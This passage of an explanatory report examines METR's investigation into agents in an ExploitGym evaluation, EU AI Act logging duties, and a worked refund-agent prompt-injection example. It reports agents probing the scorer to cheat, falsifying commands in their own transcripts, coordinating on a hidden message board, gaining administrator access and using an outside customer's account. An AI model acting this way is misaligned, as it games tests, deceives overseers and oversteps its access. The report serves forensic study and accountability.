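The two motives overlap more than the correction suggests. A language model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. When it had to choose one primary motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. METR did its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that the model often adopted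 the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Sardianos and colleagues don't accept an agent's stated reasons as evidence of a cause, because those reasons can have little to do with what determined its behaviour. The stated reasons in METR's account may deserve more weight, since agents that wanted to falsify their commands showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. METR's account of motive is therefore more convincing than one drawn from actions alone, but it is still an interpretation that nobody has tested by replay.

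METR also argues that the agents started looking for ways to cheat because some of their tasks were impossible, which led them to search widely for alternatives. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. To test METR's explanation, an investigator could give the same model solvable tasks and see whether the cheating stops. METR couldn't query the internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and restricted it after the incident. The restriction makes sense as a safety measure, but it kept METR from testing its explanation on the model behind most of the attack.

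### What stayed uncertain

As in any investigation of an agent's log, the transcripts might not show what actually ran. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found falsified commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones, and its search missed some falsifications that it found by other means.

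METR also checked for missing transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board, with container resets explaining part of the gap. This is a sensible test of completeness, but METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so its independent analysis relied on a board and transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

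METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Most individual actions had no recorded time, so METR estimated the times and checked its estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

These gaps matter most for claims that something didn't happen. OpenAI writes that it has found no evidence that the agents affected the storage company beyond using one customer's account. This wording is appropriate because it reports the result of a search. OpenAI also states that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. To check that claim, an outside auditor would need to know which records would have shown any effect and whether the agents could have changed them.

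### How delay damages the evidence

OpenAI had an earlier chance to preserve evidence. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led its staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an internal software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the repository. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, but it told METR that the move had erased the messages on the old board. METR saw only one transcript from before the move.

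The agents built a new board on 8 July. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board significantly, because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but it had no transcripts from the last period before the copy. An earlier copy would have removed this doubt.

A longer delay damages evidence of causes more than evidence of the action. If the refund company learned of the 480-euro payment twelve weeks later, the payment provider's statement would probably still show it, but the harness might have deleted the conversation and the model might no longer be available. The investigator could then prove that the agent broke the policy but could say little about why.

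### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, and an ordinary refund agent may well not qualify. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, under the 2026 Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) this duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The same dates apply to Article 14, on human oversight.

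Article 26(6) requires organisations that use these systems to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 19 of the Act as adopted in 2024 sets the same minimum for the companies that provide them. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents within short deadlines. Sardianos and colleagues note that the duty to describe a causal link applies if the link is established or reasonably likely. This is a lower standard than E2, so a company may have to report a suspected cause before it has replayed anything. It should state that the cause is untested and update the report later.

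As the two papers describe them, none of these duties requires a log that the operator can't alter. Sardianos and colleagues write that the duties assume the operator controls its own logs. A draft internet standard on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but it creates no legal duty. A company could therefore keep every log for six months, meet the retention rule and still be unable to show that its agent made no forbidden payment.

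The law doesn't make causation easier to prove in court. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases unless the defendant disproved it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### A model finding for the refund case

Suppose the refund company had set up a sealed outside ledger before the incident, and the ledger agrees with the harness's log. The refund check's settings are in a separate system with its own change history. The investigator could then report three findings:

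| | The payment | The injected sentence | The refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent paid a refund of 480 euros, which version 3 of the policy forbade | The injected sentence was a cause of the refund | The 500-euro limit was a cause of the refund |
| Evidence | Payment provider's statement; refund call in the ledger; policy text | The sentence in the customer's copy of the ticket and in the ledger's copy of the model's context | Change history showing a limit of 500 euros; the check's approval at e5 |
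| Test result | No replay needed | 14 refunds in 20 unchanged replays, 1 in 20 without the sentence: a difference of 65 points (95% interval 36 to 81) | 14 refunds in 20 unchanged replays, none in 20 with a limit of 50: a difference of 70 points (95% interval 43 to 85) |
| Assumption about the logger | The payment provider's records are accurate, and only the agent could use the account that made the refund | The ledger recorded everything the model received, and the harness couldn't change the ledger | Nobody altered the change history, and the check used the setting it shows |
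| Not established | Whether the agent made other forbidden refunds | Why the model followed the sentence; what the customer intended | Why the employee typed 500; who should have noticed |

The two causal findings would reach E2 if the ledger's completeness checks also showed no gaps. The report should give the match rate for each decision, in case the model has changed since the incident.

Without the ledger, the provider's statement would still support the payment finding. The customer's copy would show what the ticket said, but not what the harness passed to the model. About the injected sentence, the investigator could then write only that replaying this ticket usually leads to a full refund and that removing the sentence nearly always prevents it.
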